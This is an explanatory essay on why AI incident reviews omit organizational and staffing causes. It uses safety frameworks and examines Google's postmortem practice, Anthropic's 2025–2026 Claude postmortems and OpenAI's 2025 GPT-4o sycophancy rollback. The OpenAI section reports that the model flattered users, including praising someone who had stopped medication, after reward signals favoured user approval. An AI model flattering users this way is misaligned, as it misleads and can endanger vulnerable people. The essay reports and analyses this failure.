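# Why organizational and staffing causes drop out of AI incident reviews

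## What an incident review is and what counts as an organizational cause

An incident review is a written analysis of how a failure happened and what to change afterwards. Airlines, hospitals and armed forces have long written them. The software industry calls its version a postmortem, and companies that build or run AI systems have mostly adopted that form. When a chatbot misbehaves or an AI agent does damage, the company often publishes an account that traces the failure to a piece of code, a configuration setting, a change in training or a missing test. It seldom says whether the team had lost people, was new to the work or had just changed managers, though there are exceptions, some of them prominent. A company may also leave out the state of the team because nothing was wrong with it.

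Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's book on running large computer systems, says such a document should include the incident, its impact, the steps people took to limit it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions that should keep it from recurring. A follow-up action, also called an action item or a remedy, is a change that the organization commits to making. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (2004), likewise tells employers in *Investigating accidents and incidents* that an investigation is only the first step in preventing the next accident. It adds that investigators have not dug deep enough if their remedy is that operators must take care not to touch a machine's cutters.

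### Internal reviews, public write-ups and reports to regulators

A single incident can give rise to three documents, which differ in who reads them and who decides what goes in.

The internal review is for the organization's own staff. At Google, a team circulates a draft, and senior engineers check it for several things, including whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep". The team then shares the finished review with a wider group of engineers and adds it to a store of past incidents. The public write-up is for customers and the press, though competitors and plaintiffs can also read it, and the company chooses what it contains. The law determines which incidents a company must report to a regulator, and how fast. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several such laws. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models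 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. A developer can often find out within days which setting changed, but finding out how a team became short-staffed takes longer, so an early report may contain little about staffing even if nobody has hidden anything.

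Outsiders usually see only the public write-up, which may leave out subjects that the company examined internally. Somebody may have cut a page about an understaffed team from the internal review before publication. Lawyers may have run a separate inquiry under legal privilege, which lets a company withhold from a court certain documents prepared with or for its lawyers. Or nobody may have asked about staffing at all. The Health and Safety Executive concedes that fear of litigation may tempt employers not to investigate, though it argues that a thorough investigation looks good in court. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident data leave out sensitive material, such as the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts. Personnel matters are sensitive too, because they concern employees whom colleagues can identify.

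Most public write-ups by technology companies are self-reviews, in which the organization that had the incident investigates itself. An outside review comes from a body the organization does not control, such as a government accident board. Both kinds have a scope, meaning the questions, dates and evidence that the reviewers could examine or chose to examine. Within that scope, reviewers also need a stop rule, which is an often unspoken test for when to stop tracing causes further back.

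### Root causes and contributing factors

Writers define "root cause" differently. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines it as a defect in "a software or human system" whose repair gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way. An incident may have several root causes, as in Google's example of too little automation, software that crashed on bad input, and a script that was not tested enough. The Health and Safety Executive defines a root cause as the failing that leads to all the others, and says such failings are "generally management, planning or organisational". In its example, a man slips on a patch of oil. The oil was there because of poor maintenance and housekeeping, which resulted from a lack of supervision, which in turn resulted from management's lack of commitment to safety.

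So an engineer who writes "root cause: an invalid configuration value" may have met Google's definition while finding only what the British regulator would call the immediate cause. Part of the argument over whether companies find root causes is about what the term means. In both usages, the root cause is the one reviewers choose to treat as the cause whose removal would have prevented the incident. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, warned that even naming a "primary" cause is "fraught with problems", because accidents have several causes.

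A contributing factor is a condition that made an incident more likely or worse but was not enough to produce it. An organizational cause is a contributing factor that lies in an organization's structure, priorities, deadlines, resources or decision rights. A staffing cause is an organizational cause that lies in who did the work: how many people, how experienced, how busy, and how recently hired or moved. Despite the word "cause", neither is sufficient alone. For example, understaffing can make a configuration error more likely, but it can't produce one by itself.

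### Active failures, latent conditions and the four levels of HFACS

Safety researchers have recognized such causes for decades. In *Human error*, a short paper for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) divided the causes of accidents into active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as slips, lapses and broken rules. Their effects are immediate and usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, writers of procedures and top management, and may lie dormant for years. They create local conditions in which people err, such as time pressure, understaffing, inadequate equipment, fatigue and inexperience. They also leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and shift.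 An accident happens when the holes in many slices momentarily line up.

Reason added that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken, "but they need not be". A company can have good reasons to reorganize and still create a weakness by doing it. A review can therefore name an organizational cause without accusing anyone. Reason also explained why investigators stop at the person who made the error. Separating that person's act from the institution's responsibility suits managers and, at least in Britain, is legally more convenient. Reason had in mind reviews that blame a nurse or a pilot. A technical write-up that blames software instead of a person can equally fail to examine management's role.

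Shappell and Wiegmann liked the Swiss cheese model but complained that it never defined the holes. They developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) by deriving categories from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refining them with data from other services and civil agencies. HFACS has four levels. Unsafe acts are the crew's errors and violations. Preconditions are the circumstances of those acts, such as fatigue or poor communication. Unsafe supervision covers what the crew's superiors did, such as pairing two inexperienced pilots and sending them into bad weather at night. Organizational influences include budget cuts that reduce training.

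One of their examples is the airliner that crashed into the Potomac River in Washington in January 1982. The captain had repeatedly dismissed the first officer's remarks that the engine instruments looked wrong. Shappell and Wiegmann ask whether pairing a domineering captain with a junior colleague was equally responsible, and note that the official report did not specifically address this. They say only that the question is "clearly worth exploring", and the report's omission doesn't support a much stronger claim.

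The US military uses a later edition, and the Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Handbook Version 8.0* sets out a procedure for applying it. Investigators first work out what caused the mishap, then assign codes to the causes, then write a statement of the evidence for each code. The statement guards against guessing, because a code probably does not apply if its statement is hard to write. An investigator who records a lack of experience must also assess the supervisory or organizational codes, so that the analysis does not stop early. An earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *DoD HFACS7.0*, required investigators to answer directly whether the selection or staffing of personnel was a factor.

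A missing framework can't fully explain why investigators overlook organizational causes, because many overlook them even when they have one. Shappell and Wiegmann thought that safety professionals overlooked organizational errors largely because they lacked a clear framework. But the US Air Force Safety Center, presenting version 8.0 of the framework they developed, remarks that many investigators look only at the people involved, although most mishaps have supervisory or organizational influences.

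Writers on AI have begun to borrow the approach. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, treats aviation as the gold standard because its investigators almost always study the maintenance schedules, training and communication failures behind a technical fault. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to keep records of who oversaw a system and how staff could escalate a concern, so that investigators can later tell whether governance choices contributed. Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS as a model, though their own categories centre on the AI agent and its surroundings.

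### Six organizational factors that reviewers treat differently

"Organizational cause" covers several factors, and some are easier to put in writing than others. A missing second approval looks like a process fault with an obvious remedy. But if a review of a small team cites inexperience, everyone can tell who is meant, and citing a layoff implicates the executives who ordered it. The table therefore separates six factors, and its right-hand column gives the nearest categories in the Department of Defense handbook.

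| Factor | What it means | Nearest HFACS 8.0 category |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | People leave, and their knowledge of the system goes with them | No supervisory or organizational code of its own; the unit staffing code mentions continuity of operations |
| Experience | How well the people doing the work know this system | Lack of proficiency or experience; a supervisor's choice of an inexperienced person for the task |
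| Workload | How much work each person has | Pace and workload, with separate codes for the unit and for the wider organization |
| Reorganization | Changes to teams, reporting lines or ownership of systems | Change of mission or equipment, or closure of a unit; unclear or inadequate structure |
| Deadlines | Pressure to finish by a date | Unit safety culture, where time expectations override prevention |
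| Decision rights | Who may approve a change, stop it or accept its risk | Unnecessary risk authorized, including by someone at the wrong level |

The factors overlap in practice, but one can be present without the others. An engineer with twenty years in the profession may have three days on a particular system. A reorganization can leave a system without an owner without anyone leaving the company. A team can also lose half its members with no effect on an incident if the work had already moved elsewhere.

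### An invented example

In this invented case, a company runs a customer-service chatbot with a filter that removes other customers' personal details from its answers. An engineer edits the filter's configuration file and leaves one field empty, expecting the default setting to apply. Instead, the empty field turns the filter off. The colleague who approves the change is three weeks into the job. The filter's previous owner had caught the same mistake before, but she left two months earlier in a reorganization that dissolved her team. The chatbot shows customers one another's addresses for four hours.

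Here is the cause as a reviewer might write it at each of the four levels, with the technical fault added at the top.

| Level | The cause | The remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | The software took an empty field as an instruction to switch the filter off | Make the software reject empty fields |
| Unsafe act | An engineer approved a change that switched the filter off | Show approvers a warning when a change affects the filter |
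| Precondition | The approver had three weeks' experience and did not know what an empty field does | Train new approvers on the filter |
| Supervision | The team's manager let a newcomer approve changes to a privacy filter alone | Require a second approver |
| Organizational influence | The company dissolved the team that owned the filter and appointed no new owner | Require a named successor and a handover before a reorganization takes effect |

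All of these sentences are true. Asking which cause would have prevented the incident if removed doesn't settle the choice either. No addresses would have leaked if the software had rejected the empty field, or if the owner had still been there to catch the mistake as she had before.

The technical version is the surer way to stop this error, because software that rejects empty fields is certain to catch it, whereas a newly appointed owner might have missed it. The organizational version can prevent other errors too, since the departed owner probably looked after other settings with quirks that haven't caused problems yet. The Health and Safety Executive uses a row of dominoes to illustrate the general point that dealing with the immediate cause prevents only this sequence of events, while dealing with the root causes can prevent a whole series.

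Now suppose the company publishes only the technical explanation but promises to assign a named owner to every safety filter. The promise makes little sense unless some filters had no owner, which the write-up does not list as a cause. This is a cause implied by a remedy. A remedy is weaker evidence than an explicit finding, because managers also push through improvements they already wanted after an incident.

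The example is easier than a real case because it assumes that the owner would have caught the error. After a real incident, outsiders may learn from the press only that a reorganization took place two months earlier. If the owner had not known about the quirk either, her departure would not help explain the incident.

### Five questions for each case

With that difficulty in mind, a reader can put the same questions to any incident review, whether it concerns a chatbot, a self-driving car or a space shuttle:

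1. Who wrote it, and does the organization that had the incident control them?
2. What was its scope: which questions, which dates, which evidence?
3. Which causes did the reviewers name, and at which level do those causes lie?
4. What would the remedies change, and does any of them presuppose a weakness that the reviewers never listed as a cause?
5. What do other sources, such as court records, regulators' findings, news reports or former employees, establish about the organization at the time, and does anything beyond timing connect those facts to the failure?

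## Blameless postmortems: Google's template and Anthropic's engineering write-ups

Engineers writing a blameless postmortem assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and look for causes in systems and processes. John Allspaw made an influential case for the practice in a 2012 essay on Etsy's engineering blog, which he later reposted on his own blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. The practice matters for staffing causes because its rules govern what engineers may write about their colleagues and managers.

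Allspaw was mainly worried about losing information. An engineer who expects a reprimand has a reason to keep quiet about the details. Managers then learn less about how people do their daily work, weaknesses stay hidden, and errors become more likely, which leads to more reprimands. Etsy therefore let engineers who had contributed to an outage explain what they did, saw, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. They were still accountable in another sense, since Etsy wanted them heavily involved in working out remedies.

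Much of this came from safety research. Sidney Dekker, who writes on human error, gave the name "Bad Apple Theory" to the belief that a company can eliminate errors by removing careless people. Like Dekker, Allspaw preferred a "just culture", in which an organization balances safety and accountability by studying the situation an engineer was in. He took the idea of a "second story" from the book *Behind Human Error*. The first story about an outage is that somebody made a mistake, and the second is that the mistake was an effect of "systemic vulnerabilities deeper inside the organization".

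Safety researchers call the people who do the work the "sharp end" and their managers the "blunt end". Allspaw wanted the blunt end to learn how work was actually done, rather than how it looked in procedures and project charts. The original idea therefore doesn't protect management from scrutiny. But the essay is about engineers and punishment, and gives no example of an outage that Etsy traced to understaffing or a rushed schedule.

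Google described its own version of the blameless postmortem in the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, which cites Allspaw, and recommended it to other organizations (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, *Postmortem Action Items*, 2017). Allspaw had written about individuals, but Google included teams as well, and wants authors to identify causes "without indicting any individual or team for bad or inappropriate behavior". Writing that a team had just lost its two most experienced engineers doesn't indict the team, but a cautious author could easily think it does and leave it out.

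### Google's template, field by field

Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an invented outage to show engineers how to fill in the company's template. News of a new Shakespeare sonnet sends 88 times the usual traffic to a Shakespeare search service. People search for a word that appears in none of his other works, each failed search leaks a little of the servers' resources, and the service goes down for 66 minutes.

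| Field | What the example contains | Room for a staffing cause |
|---|---|---|
| Date, authors, status | Three authors, by username | None |
| Summary and impact | An estimated 1.21 billion lost queries | None, since impact means the effect on users and revenue |
| Root causes | Very high load combined with a resource leak | Yes; in a footnote Google suggests asking "why" five times to find contributing factors |
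| Trigger | A sudden increase in traffic | Little, since the trigger is the event that set off the failure |
| Resolution and detection | Extra capacity and a fix; an automatic alert | Some, if a stretched team was slow to notice or respond |
| Action items | Nine, each with a type, an owner and a space for a bug number | Some, if the remedy has an owner who can carry it out |
| Lessons learned | What went well, what went wrong, where the team got lucky | Yes |
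| Timeline | About 100 minutes, starting with the news of the sonnet | Only if the author goes back to before the outage |
| Supporting information | A link to a monitoring dashboard | Possible, for example a staff rota |

Google's template can record a staffing cause, as its own example shows. Under "What went wrong", the fictional engineers say they are "out of practice" in dealing with cascading failures, in which overload spreads from one group of servers to the next. Two of the remedies address this by updating the instructions and scheduling a rehearsal at the next disaster exercise. However, the engineers list their lack of practice as a lesson rather than a root cause, and they don't ask how it came about. They might have been too busy to rehearse, or the people who handled the last such failure might have left.

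Another lapse gets even less attention. During the recovery, somebody calculates how many extra servers the service needs and is wrong by a factor of about ten. Most of the other human actions in the timeline have usernames attached, but this one doesn't, and it doesn't come up again in the lessons or the remedies. That is tactful, but it also means that nobody asks whether the person was tired, new or rushed.

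One of the nine remedies is a decision about release pace. The outage has used up the service's error budget, the amount of failure Google tolerates, so the team must stop releasing changes for a month or seek an exception. Release pace can therefore be part of a Google postmortem, though here it appears as a remedy and not as a cause.

Google's rules for remedies make staffing causes harder to include. Some bug numbers are blank in the example, but Google's later handbook is stricter. In a good postmortem, every action item has an owner, a tracking number, a priority and a verifiable end state, because teams tend to forget remedies that nobody owns or tracks. "Hire two engineers by June" would meet these requirements, but its owner would have to be someone who controls hiring, and at Google the service's technical leads vet and approve the list. Google also holds "FixIt" weeks twice a year,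 with small rewards for the engineers who close the most action items, but few engineers can complete a hiring plan in a week.

Google also wants remedies to improve systems, not people. It criticizes an action item to "make humans less error-prone", for much the same reason that the Health and Safety Executive rejects telling operators to take care. The rule is sensible, but an engineer who applies it mechanically may classify staffing as "people" and leave it out too, even though the number of engineers on a rota is as much a part of the system as the software.

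Google doesn't go that far. In one of its examples, an outage lasts longer because an on-call engineer missed a training session and doesn't know how to run a command. Google's sample response openly mentions the missed training and suggests making it compulsory before anyone goes on call. It also warns against relying on training in the long run, since people forget it under pressure.

The handbook mentions workload and priorities, but not as things to look for after a first outage. Google warns that overloaded teams write poor postmortems, without listing overload as a possible cause of the outage. It suggests asking whether new features are taking priority over reliability fixes, but only after similar incidents recur. It also criticizes a deliberately bad postmortem for singling out an employee who gave in to pressure and mismanaged a handoff between sites, but doesn't discuss where the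 pressure came from.

### Two readings of "blameless"

Some engineers take "blameless" to mean that a postmortem must not name a culprit. An author who can't stop at "Bob ran the wrong command" has to explain why the command was easy to get wrong and why Bob was running it, which can reveal organizational causes. Others take it to mean that a postmortem must not discuss individuals at all. The author then can't say how long Bob had been in the job or what his manager had decided, so the postmortem omits the organizational cause too.

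Allspaw clearly meant only to rule out blaming individuals. He assumes that an engineer's action made sense to the engineer at the time, and wants the postmortem to find out why. "I had never worked on this system" and "we had to ship by Friday" would both answer that question. Etsy also told its reviewers to focus on the environment and circumstances in which people worked. Industry guides often use shorter formulas that fit either reading. *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from the software company PagerDuty, tells writers to concentrate on how a mistake was made instead of who made it. Under that rule, a reviewer could include an engineer's inexperience because it helps explain how the mistake happened, or leave it out because it describes the person who made it.

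In The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, an engineer complains about the stricter reading. The engineer describes teams that never reach the underlying cause because they shut down discussion as soon as a colleague's mistake comes up, saying "we can't talk about what Chuck did". Other teams write "human error" and promise to take more care. One engineer's experience is evidence that the strict reading exists, but not that it is common. A reader who says they coined the term "blameless postmortem" commented that the article differed somewhat from their own concept, so even supporters don't quite agree on what the practice is.

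The same article illustrates two limits of the more permissive reading. In its example of digging deeper, an engineer takes every server offline with a maintenance tool, and the deeper cause is that the tool selects all servers by default. That is a better answer than "Bob was careless", but it is still a technical one. The author also notes that people who hear about an intern deleting a company's database often blame the chief technology officer (CTO). A company has only one CTO, so a postmortem that cites a decision made at that level also identifies a culprit.

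After Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in the spring of 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads the tool, publicly explained the mistake in blameless terms. According to ITPro, he wrote that such a thing is never an individual's fault: "it's the process, the culture, or the infra". He specifically blamed a manual release step that Anthropic should have automated better. An outside expert told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic seemed to lack the multiple checks that large companies usually have, while Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed its normal safeguards. Cherny listed culture as a possible cause, but his explanation covered only process and infrastructure.

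### What large studies of incidents count as causes

Researchers who study outages in bulk mostly work from postmortems, so they can easily miss whatever the writers left out. For *AutoARTS* (2023), the largest such study at the time, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues read the records of 2,051 high-impact incidents in 468 Microsoft Azure services. They also read the engineers' discussions and the repair work that followed, and questioned the people responsible when something was unclear. They identified 346 categories of contributing factors, grouped under ten headings.

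Problems with detection, such as missing alarms, contributed to 61% of incidents. Mistakes in writing code, configuration or documentation contributed to 50%, and problems with the service's dependencies contributed to 37%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the average incident had about 3.6 contributing factors.

None of the ten headings is about staffing, and neither is any of the ten commonest finer categories. Two headings come close to an organizational cause:

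- "Process", at 18%, covers human error, flawed processes and missing ones. An exhausted engineer's slip and a missing approval rule would both fall under it. These incidents also took the longest to resolve, at 123 hours on average.
- "Dependency" usually means another service, but Dogga and colleagues also use it for some problems at a boundary between teams.

Missing or inadequate troubleshooting guides, a narrower category, contributed to 9% of incidents. Guides might be lacking because an expert left without writing anything down or because nobody had time to write them, but both cases would get the same label.

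Looking for more causes doesn't necessarily lead to organizational ones. In one incident, a single customer sent a service 60 times the load it could handle, and the original reviewer labeled the cause as load passing a threshold. Dogga and colleagues found six factors, all of them technical, including missing limits on requests, a resource leak and a lack of automatic monitoring.

They created categories only for causes that they found in actual incidents, which keeps the list usable. But if review writers seldom mention turnover, a list built from their reviews is unlikely to have a label for it, and the missing label is poor evidence that turnover seldom matters. This matters outside research because Microsoft's engineering leaders use totals of this kind to decide where to invest.

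Google's figures have the same ambiguity. *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of the company's postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Software was the largest category of root cause, at 41.35%, followed by "development process failure" at 20.23%. The second category could cover anything from a skipped test to an organizational problem, such as a team with nobody free to review code. In slides on Google's postmortem data, Lueder (2015) listed "What about 'human errors'?" among the unsolved problems of classifying causes.

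Studies of AI services have so far used similar categories. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 high-severity incidents in systems that run large language models for users. It sorts them into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Only the last category has a name broad enough to suggest an organizational cause. The labelers agreed closely, with a score of about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but they could have agreed just as closely if the categories left out a cause.

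*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examines incidents at Microsoft, likewise identifies infrastructure as the main cause. One of its recommendations does touch on organization. It calls for getting an incident to the right team "with fewer hops", which suggests that teams sometimes pass it around first.

### Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025

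In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. On 12 September, Anthropic wrote in a status page post, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes, and it promised a technical postmortem. It published the postmortem five days later, introducing it as a "technical report on three bugs" that would also explain why the fixes took time, so the scope was technical from the start.

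A condensed version that circulates online, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), describes the bugs:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among servers then raised the share to 16% at its peak on 31 August.
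- On 25 August, engineers misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The models occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing each next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The model sometimes lost its most probable next word.

In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a problem related to the compiler fault. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had been hiding the deeper fault, which then began to do damage. It would be useful to know whether the same people wrote and removed the workaround. If they didn't, the cause may have been a problem of turnover or handover rather than an ordinary misjudgement, but the technical explanation would be the same in either case.

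The postmortem does name an organizational factor. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that its privacy rules limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. This company policy contributed to the delay, but it has a good purpose, so it illustrates Reason's point that the decisions behind a latent condition need not be mistakes. Anthropic added that it had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its systems.

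Anthropic's decision to run Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, also appears as background. Each kind needs its own adjustments, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that outside engineers saw this as a central difficulty. Using three suppliers is a choice about resources, and it gave Anthropic more combinations of hardware and software to test.

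Anthropic also wrote that the problems were due to "infrastructure bugs alone". It was denying that it had lowered quality to cope with demand, so the phrase isn't a finding that its teams were well staffed. To address the weaknesses it had described, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests of answer quality, continuous testing on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints.

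### Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026

Seven months later, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence, and accepted this in return for much shorter waits. After complaints, it reversed the change on 7 April and called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff".

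The 26 March change applied to sessions left idle for more than an hour. When the user returned, Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, to reduce the text it had to process. A bug made it keep discarding reasoning on every later turn. The model continued working, but increasingly without a record of why it had chosen a course of action. The deletions also stopped Anthropic from reusing earlier processing, which it believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast.

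This bug got past human reviewers, automated code review, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them changed how the tool displayed the model's thinking. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The company added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, limiting text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had revealed no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic gives no other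 figure for lost quality. It withdrew the line on 20 April.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic explains the technical side candidly and in detail, but includes much less about the people involved.

| Subject | What Anthropic wrote | What it left out | Weakness that a remedy implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | "We" throughout, apart from a mention of internal staff | Which teams made and reviewed the changes, how experienced they were, whether anyone had recently left or moved | Too few staff used the same version as customers |
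| Workload | Nothing | How many changes each reviewer handled, and in how much time | None about people; the automated reviewer lacked code from related projects |
| Release pace | The dates, and several weeks of testing for the prompt change | Whether the launch of Opus 4.7 set a deadline for it | Some changes reached all users before problems had time to appear |
| Ownership | The 26 March bug lay where three parts of the system meet | Who was responsible for that area, and who approved the lower default | Prompt changes had loose controls and were hard to audit |

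Release pace is the clearest of the causes implied by the remedies. For any change that might make the model less intelligent, Anthropic promised broader tests, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", during which engineers watch a change before extending it. The promise suggests that Anthropic wasn't already doing these things consistently. The postmortem has no section on why, and the reason could be competitive pressure, a shortage of people or that nobody had thought them necessary.

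It is easier to read too much into the promise that more staff will use the public version. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports as fact that staff were using different builds and that this was one reason the company missed the problems. In Anthropic's more complicated account, engineers did test public versions but still missed the idle-session bug because the display change hid it in most sessions.

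Human reviewers also missed the bug, but Anthropic's remedy for code review covers only the automated tool. Anthropic reran that tool on the faulty code and found that Opus 4.7 caught the bug when given the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. It promised to give the tool such code in future, but made no promise of more time or colleagues for human reviewers. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's remark that reviewing code became the new bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude Code had automated writing it. Reviewers may have been overloaded in March, but Cherny did not date the bottleneck to that month or connect it with the bug.

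The best-documented organizational pressure is on computing power. Shortly before the postmortem, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described outages, tighter usage limits at peak hours and widespread speculation that the company was short of capacity. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion. All three changes in the postmortem cut the amount of text that Claude produced or processed. That would help a company short of computing power, but it would also address user complaints about slow answers and exhausted usage limits. Those complaints are largely the reasons Anthropic gives, and both explanations could be true.

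Anthropic discussed compute capacity outside the postmortem, telling Fortune (2026) that compute was a constraint across the industry and that it was adding more as fast as it responsibly could. It said the Claude Code problems had "specific technical causes that we documented in full in our postmortem".

### Postmortems written for customers

A company can fairly reply that it writes such a post for customers, who want to know what broke and whether it works again. Willison (2026), a programmer who uses Claude Code heavily, highlighted the idle-session bug because he had 11 idle sessions open at the time. He recommended the post to anyone building similar tools because it detailed how they fail. An account of the reviewers' workload would have helped neither him nor those developers. Customers had also spent weeks wondering whether they were imagining the decline, and the technical explanation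 confirmed that it was real.

This reply is more convincing about staffing than about computing power, because customers did ask about computing power. In the discussion InfoQ reports, one commenter suspected that Anthropic had cut the reasoning in idle sessions to save money and that speed was "a convenient excuse". Others raised technical matters the post doesn't cover, such as how often Claude Code hands work to a cheaper model. A business that depends on the tool also has a practical reason to want to know whether the pressures behind the three changes are still there.

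Anthropic may have discussed workload in an unpublished internal review. Google recommends sharing a postmortem as widely as possible, perhaps even with customers. That spreads the technical lessons, but if a company writes only one document for employees and customers, its engineers have to describe their own team's weaknesses to customers.

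## Two chatbot failures of 2025: OpenAI's flattering update and xAI's Grok

Anthropic's postmortems mostly concerned the software and settings around a model. In 2025, two competitors had to explain why their chatbots had started flattering people or posting propaganda, and in each case part of the explanation was a decision by employees. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain the behavior of Grok, the chatbot that answers users on his social network X, three times.

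### OpenAI's posts of 29 April and 2 May

OpenAI rolled out the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them to win their approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects reported examples. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could tell something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

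OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised better training and prompts, more evaluations and more testing by users before release. The post didn't mention OpenAI's own testers or the decision to launch. Willison (2025) found it thin but compared the follow-up, published three days later, to "a good outage postmortem".

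The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), begins with how the company trains model updates. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight of each signal therefore affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

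For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone, but if both signals count equally, the flattering answer wins with an average of 7.5 to 6.5, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI then explained why its checks had not stopped the update. It ran four kinds:

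- Automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality, generally looked good. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the update.
- In "vibe checks", employees talked with the model at length to judge how it behaved. Some of them felt that it was slightly off.

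OpenAI launched the update because the test results were good, despite the testers' unease. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

That is an organizational cause, and OpenAI named it openly. The fault lay in who had the power to decide, because the testers could give an opinion but had no veto. OpenAI conceded that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than recognized safety risks. Its main remedy was a promise to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user tests look good. It also admitted that it had been wrong not to focus on people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The post shows that technology companies do sometimes publish organizational causes.

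OpenAI's only remark about staffing is that the testers are "experienced model designers" who know the company's rules for model behaviour well. The post does not give their number, the time they had or the team they belonged to, and it attributes the launch decision only to "we". Three months later, the Georgetown technologists still listed who was accountable for authorizing the release as an open question.

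The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. OpenAI didn't name it as a cause in either of its posts about the update, though the company's first emergency measure was to change the system prompt. That doesn't settle whether the original prompt was at fault, because a new prompt can suppress bad behaviour that comes from training.

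### What employees told the New York Times

In November 2025 the New York Times published a much fuller account of the decision, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. One of these, which employees came to call HH, stood out in user tests. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's review mentions in general terms that such tests measure "usage patterns", but it doesn't report that HH brought people back more often. How often users returned had become an important measure for Nick Turley,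 the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update. He had introduced such measures in early 2023, over the objections of colleagues who didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. One member told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and over-the-top in the language it used to validate users. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

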